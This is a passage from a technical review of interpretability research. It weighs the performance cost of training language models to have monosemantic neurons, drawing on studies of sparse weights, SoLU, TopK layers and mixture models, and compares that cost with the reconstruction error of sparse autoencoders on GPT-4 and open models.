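A different measure of interpretability gave a more mixed result. The team replaced each activation in a circuit with one of two values, to test whether a unit means simply "present" or "absent". With the number of nonzero weights fixed, circuits in larger models tended to tolerate this replacement better. But at a fixed model size, sparser weights made circuits smaller and less tolerant of the replacement. The results were noisy. Some units that failed the test were still understandable, such as one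 that had three levels, for text outside a list, in a list and in a nested list.

Gao and colleagues did not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. The main obstacle is the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros keep programs from using these units efficiently. On Nvidia's H100, the special units can do about 16 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the chip. Better software could recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues argue that models with scattered zeros can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

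Their more modest goal is to build a series of interpretable models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts, which could make training more efficient. Later work still studies small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, examines one of the original coding models and a sparse model trained on simple stories. Mack and colleagues' models, which build in sparse features without sparse weights, are much larger.

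### Do larger models need fewer monosemantic neurons?

If large models perform well partly because few of their neurons are monosemantic, training them to have more monosemantic neurons should harm performance more as they grow. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Learning from Emergence* and propose inhibiting monosemantic neurons during training.

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) disputes both the argument and the recommendation. It reports no clear relation between model size and monosemanticity. Its experiments use direct preference optimization, which further trains an already trained language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training could make models more monosemantic by the paper's measure. Adding a penalty that encouraged monosemanticity widened the margin between preferred and rejected answers and improved results on three datasets.

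These experiments use decorrelation, meaning that different parts of the activations carry different information, as an indirect measure of monosemanticity. But polysemantic neurons can also be uncorrelated. For example, the two rotated neurons for French and music described earlier are uncorrelated if the two features are independent and vary equally.

The two papers also test slightly different claims. Inhibiting monosemantic neurons could help a network of one size without explaining why larger networks do better. A penalty that helps during preference training, when the model already has most of its knowledge, might still raise the loss if applied from the start of training. Deciding between the papers would require measuring the share of monosemantic neurons with the same strict test in models of many sizes, then changing that share during training and recording the loss. Neither paper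 gives a reason to expect a particular trend in the interpretability tax as models get larger.

### The trends side by side

The following table collects the trends from the experiments that compared more than one size.

| Study | What happened as size increased | Sizes compared | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone (Elhage and colleagues) | Size penalty grew, within a range of 30 to 50% | Not reported | Total parameters |
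| SoLU with LayerNorm (Elhage and colleagues) | No trend in performance; interpretability gain shrank at 64 layers | Up to about 50 billion parameters | Total parameters |
| TopK on hidden states (Takahashi and colleagues) | Gap grew with depth, from 0.09 to over 0.2 nats; little change with width | 8 to 24 layers, width 1,024 to 2,048 | Active coordinates, training tokens |
| TopK in the MLP (Korznikov and colleagues) | Fitted law assumes the same percentage cost at every width | 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer | Depth, training tokens |
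| Activation penalty (Cetin and colleagues) | Accuracy difference went from 0 to −0.3 points | 0.5 to 2 billion parameters | Total parameters |
| Monet (Park and colleagues) | Accuracy 0.6 to 1.0 points lower, with no trend | 0.85 to 4.1 billion parameters | Training tokens |
| MoE-X (Yang and colleagues) | Gap to an ordinary mixture went from 0.03 nats to about zero | 180 and 555 million active parameters | Active parameters, number of experts |
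| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Trade-off between loss and interpretability improved | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Number of layers |
| Toy networks (Liu, Liu and Gore) | Loss fell more slowly without superposition | Width 8 to 1,024 | Number of features |

The studies with the smallest costs are hard to interpret. Cetin and colleagues did not score their neurons, and SoLU with LayerNorm may have let superposition return. A change of 0.3 points in accuracy or 0.03 nats between two sizes could be due to chance. Sparser routing seems to make the neurons of mixture models less polysemantic, but that comparison varied the models' design rather than their size.

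The cost grows most clearly with model size when the constraint applies to everything that passes between layers. This fits the theoretical claim that the hidden state gains most from superposition, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the largest ones. The leading developers do not publish their models' parameter counts, so the rough yardstick here is 700 billion, the upper end of the range that Liu, Liu and Gore discuss. The largest SoLU model is 14 times smaller, and the largest Monet model is about 170 times smaller. The weight-sparse models have at least 7,000 times fewer nonzero weights. SoLU with LayerNorm is the only method in the table tested above 5 billion parameters.

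## Does an efficient network need neurons with several meanings?

How much performance a network loses when training discourages polysemantic neurons depends partly on why ordinary networks have them. Researchers have proposed three explanations, and each implies a different drop in performance.

| Claim | Cost of having only monosemantic neurons | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Every capable network must have polysemantic neurons | No capable network could pay it | One capable network in which every neuron has a single meaning |
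| Sharing neurons is the best use of a fixed width | A higher loss or a wider layer | A monosemantic network that matches the best ordinary network of the same width |
| Polysemantic neurons are a by-product of the usual training | Nothing, once the training changes | Evidence that removing them raises the loss even in wide layers, however one trains |

More than one of these claims can be partly true, since neurons in the same network may be polysemantic for different reasons.

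### The counting argument

The claim that polysemantic neurons are unavoidable is based on counting features and neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* states that if a model represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must correspond to several features. Bricken and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, that no change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic.

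An efficient network plausibly needs neurons with several meanings, because a large model may have far more features than neurons. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a full map of the concepts in a leading model may need billions or trillions of features. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model described earlier, has 98,304 neurons in each of 48 layers, or about 4.7 million in total. If it had a billion features, each neuron would have to help represent more than 200 of them on average.

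But the argument works only if the features are unrelated. Monosemantic neurons can combine to represent narrower features, as in the earlier soccer-player example, and 20 on/off neurons have about a million combinations. Many of the billions of features might be such combinations.

Having more features than neurons also implies only that at least one neuron has several meanings. A layer with 1,000 neurons and 1,100 unrelated features could have 999 monosemantic neurons and one that responds to the other 101 features. Nobody has built a capable language model with only monosemantic neurons, but a few failed attempts don't prove that it's impossible.

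### Efficient in what?

The claim about fixed width has more support. In the toy model of Scherlis and colleagues, each feature gets a share of a layer's capacity, and the shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. Giving one feature a whole dimension therefore leaves less for the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that polysemanticity may be an efficient way to encode features when dimensions are scarce, and is not necessarily a failure of training. The book adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions.

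Width isn't always the scarce resource, however. Suppose a neuron responds to ten unrelated features, each present on 1% of tokens, so that it is active on about 10% of tokens. Ten separate neurons would each be active on 1%, for about the same total activity. On hardware that did work only for active neurons, the monosemantic version would need no more computation, though it would need more memory.

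Shi and colleagues attribute this point to Elhage and colleagues' work on toy models and describe a related experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026). Kong's team split neurons into several neurons with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. On tasks built from logical rules, the resulting wider layers were less polysemantic and more accurate than the original narrow ones, especially when each original neuron had to represent many features. Splitting the connections at random worked nearly as well, so the gain did not depend on knowing which features to separate.

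### Compressing a sparse layer

Korznikov and colleagues tested what happens when a sparse layer's features have to fit into fewer neurons. They took one MLP layer from their sparse model, with 8,192 neurons of which eight are active at a time, and distilled it into a dense layer with 1,024 neurons. The dense layer received the same inputs and learned only to match the sparse layer's outputs, not to predict text. Its normalized squared error fell to 0.078, so it reproduced most of what the sparse layer does.

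To find which dense neurons correspond to a given sparse neuron, the team averaged the dense neurons' activations over the tokens on which the sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the reverse calculation, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's total. The four sparse neurons that contribute most to one dense neuron have little in common. They promote parts of the body after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

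The figure of 150 follows almost entirely from the figure of 20. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons uses 20 dense neurons, there are about 164,000 pairings, or 160 for each of the 1,024 dense neurons. The figure of 20 is more informative. Each sparse neuron uses only 2% of the dense layer, but that is still far more than one neuron, which suggests that the layer distinguishes sparse neurons by combinations of dense ones. Consistent with this, each dense neuron's weights resemble a weighted average of the weights of its sparse neurons, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline.

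The averages may overstate the sharing. Eight sparse neurons are active at once, so if one of them excites a dense neuron, that activity also counts toward the averages for the other seven. This also affects the team's finding that sparse neurons which often fire together use similar sets of dense neurons. If two sparse neurons fire on mostly the same tokens, their averages will be similar whatever the dense layer has learned.

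The experiment shows that a layer with an eighth as many neurons can do most of what the original does, using neurons that mix unrelated meanings. Testing whether mixing is the best use of 1,024 neurons would require comparing this layer with a monosemantic one of the same width. One could, for example, keep the 1,024 most useful sparse neurons, retrain them and measure the error.

The dense layer is also narrower than the sparse one and has no TopK rule. In the earlier interpretability test, a dense model scored much lower than the sparse model of the same width. Dropping the TopK rule may therefore produce many polysemantic neurons even without compression. Training a dense copy with 8,192 neurons would separate the effect of width from that of the TopK rule.

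The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary dense models get their polysemantic neurons by compression. The copy had to reproduce the work of 8,192 sparse neurons because its teacher had them. A dense model that learns from text has no such teacher, and may learn a different or smaller set of features. The models needed to check this are already public. The team's dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer learned from the same data in the same order and reached about the same loss as the sparse model. If its neurons were also mixtures of the sparse model's neurons, the case for compression would be much stronger.

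### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Some polysemantic neurons may not make a network more efficient. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) showed that they can arise by chance even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and present it as a cause in addition to compression.

The mechanism starts with the network's random initial weights, which by chance are slightly larger for each feature on one neuron than on the others. In the team's toy model, a penalty on activity then shrinks the feature's small weights while the largest one grows, until a single neuron represents the feature. If two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron, they may both end up there.

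With n features and m neurons, any two features start on the same neuron with probability 1/m, so about n²/2m pairs do. What happens next depends on the signs of the weights, because neurons in this model can be negative. If both features push the neuron in the same direction, they interfere, and one of them loses its place. If they push in opposite directions, a ReLU at the output separates them perfectly, and nothing in training drives them apart. That happens for about half of the pairs, which leaves about

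n² / 4m

polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons fitted this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and four at the largest.

A network with one neuron per feature would reconstruct its inputs equally well, so removing these polysemantic neurons need not reduce performance. Widening the layer removes them slowly. By the formula, their expected number falls to one only at 16,384 neurons, or 64 for each feature. Changing how training starts or proceeds may be much more efficient, as it was for Jermyn and colleagues, whose networks reached the same loss whether their neurons were mostly monosemantic or mostly polysemantic.

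Two features sharing a neuron by accident is unusually harmless in the toy model, because the model receives only one feature at a time and the two never clash. A neuron after a ReLU also can't be negative, so it can't separate two features by sign. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte's team observed the mechanism in trained models too, but add that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to a trained model's polysemanticity.

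Chance probably doesn't fully explain why neurons in language models have several meanings. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss, and a method that removed only accidental extra meanings should not need so many. But the TopK rule itself may account for part of the increase, because a limit of eight active neurons restricts the layer whether or not its neurons are monosemantic.

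Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron activates for several concepts, the inputs may share a word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about both money and rivers looks polysemantic if researchers count concepts, but it may just detect the word.

### Are ordinary neurons good enough?

Researchers may not need to sacrifice performance to get monosemantic neurons if they can explain a model's behavior with the neurons it already has. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons. They looked for small sets of neurons that make the model choose the right verb form, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

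To test a set of neurons, they replaced the activation of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb as strongly as before. They also replaced only the neurons in the set, which should remove the preference. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the text, were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. A similar number of sparse-autoencoder features was needed for the same result. Further tests on two of Google's Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion.

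Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no privileged basis, instead of the activations after the nonlinearity. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Estimating each neuron's importance more accurately closed the remaining gap.

The team then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that were important for this question and selected 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When the team suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

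This weakens the case for monosemantic training when the goal is to explain one behavior on one kind of input. But a small circuit can consist of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to English dialogue and three unrelated kinds of text. It would seem to have a single meaning in an experiment that used only English dialogue. The verb and capital tests use similarly narrow sets of sentences, so they can't show what the same neurons do on other text. Anyone who wants to know that a neuron has no other role, for example to monitor a model on unfamiliar inputs, still needs neurons with one meaning or a way to separate the meanings.

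A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues removed connections as well as neurons, they needed on the order of 100,000 connections to preserve 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. Training with sparse weights directly reduces the number of connections, so it could be worth the loss in performance even if ordinary neurons were easy to label. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

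Their results also give a reason to expect the performance loss from suppressing superposition to shrink. They suggest that newer designs, such as mixtures of experts, already tend toward sparse MLP activity because it helps performance. If so, some of the sparsity that interpretability researchers want may come without a separate constraint.

### The cost of decoding a finished model

The main alternative to suppressing superposition is to leave it in place and train a sparse autoencoder on the finished model. Researchers estimate how much the autoencoder misses by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measuring how much the model's loss rises.

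In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. When they replaced the activations at one point in the network with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute.

By another common measure, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. This measure compares the increase in loss caused by the autoencoder with the increase caused by setting all the activations to zero, which ruins the model. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, and setting the activations to zero raises it to 12. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.18 has recovered 98.2% of the difference. But by the compute law used earlier, reaching a loss of 2.18 takes less than a fifth of the compute needed to reach 2.

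A bigger autoencoder would help, but perhaps not enough. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, which includes a minimum error that depends on how many units are active. With 32 active units, the formula implies that even an autoencoder with unlimited units would leave about 20% of the variance unexplained. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure or unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error, so decoding gets harder as models grow.

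*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives newer figures for several open models. Its autoencoders are much smaller, with four units per dimension and 64 active at a time, and replace the output of one middle layer. To illustrate, the last column below applies the compute law to a model with a loss of 2.5 nats.

| Model | Rise in loss, in nats | Equivalent cut in training compute |
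|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.080 | 47% |
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 59% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 84% |

These increases are about as large as the 0.09 to 0.24 nats that applying TopK to the hidden states added to the loss of Takahashi and colleagues' models. Those models used TopK in nearly every layer, whereas each autoencoder here replaces only one layer. Explaining a whole model this way would mean replacing many layers, and errors from one layer would pass into the next.

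Delisle and Tan also show that standard scores can hide most of the error. In the middle layers of many models, a few extremely large activations put nearly all the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction scores very well even if it reproduces everything else badly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Removing the direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards reduced the rise in loss from 0.115 to 0.065 nats.

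### Does decoding find the right features?

An autoencoder can reach a low loss even if its units don't match what the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues could test this because they knew the neurons of their sparse model. The output of each MLP layer is a sum of eight vectors, one from each active neuron, which is the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders assume. The team trained an autoencoder with the correct total number of units and the correct number of active units. It reconstructed the output well, with a normalized error of 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true vector and the closest vector the autoencoder found was only 0.465.

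A transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input, did better on both measures, with an error of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.709. The gap persisted across different numbers of active units and different sparsity rules. Methods that imitate a layer's computation may therefore be better at finding its real units than methods that only reconstruct its output, but even the transcoder's match was far from exact.

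The result can also depend on the random seed. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that about 47 of the 50 most important units in one autoencoder had no close match in another that differed only in its seed. Removing the dominant direction largely fixed this for the most important units, but across all units only 44 to 68% had a match in another run, depending on the model.

An autoencoder's units can also be polysemantic. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this follows from requiring an accurate reconstruction with few active units. It attributes this to features often occurring together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present 90% of the time occur together 81% of the time, so combining them in one unit saves an active unit on most inputs. Decoding therefore involves a compromise between accuracy,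 sparsity and single meanings, much like the one researchers face when they constrain the network itself.

### Who pays

The loss in these replacement tests reflects errors in the autoencoder's explanation of the model. Users still run the original GPT-4, and the autoencoder doesn't affect its answers. A constraint during training changes the model itself, so either its predictions get worse or its developer pays for more width or compute. Decoding also works on models that already exist, and researchers can replace a poor autoencoder without retraining the model.

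Few developers would accept a model that performed as if it had been trained with 90% less compute. When the autoencoder is used only to explain GPT-4, this loss doesn't affect users, but it limits what researchers can conclude. The part of GPT-4 that the autoencoder captures is only enough to match the performance of a much weaker model, and whatever makes GPT-4 better may lie in the part it misses. Rare behaviors are a particular concern, because an autoencoder could miss one entirely with almost no effect on the average loss.

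Monosemantic neurons would not leave this kind of gap, because researchers could study the units the network computes with instead of a reconstruction that introduces errors. They could still describe a neuron wrongly, or overlook features in the attention layers or the residual stream.

Developers could close the gap in a decoded model by running it with the autoencoder in place, so that later layers receive only the decoded features. The model itself would then perform worse, as it does when constrained during training. *Codebook Features*, described earlier, uses a similar setup. Its bottleneck stays in the model, and the model's loss remained higher than the ordinary model's even after fine-tuning.
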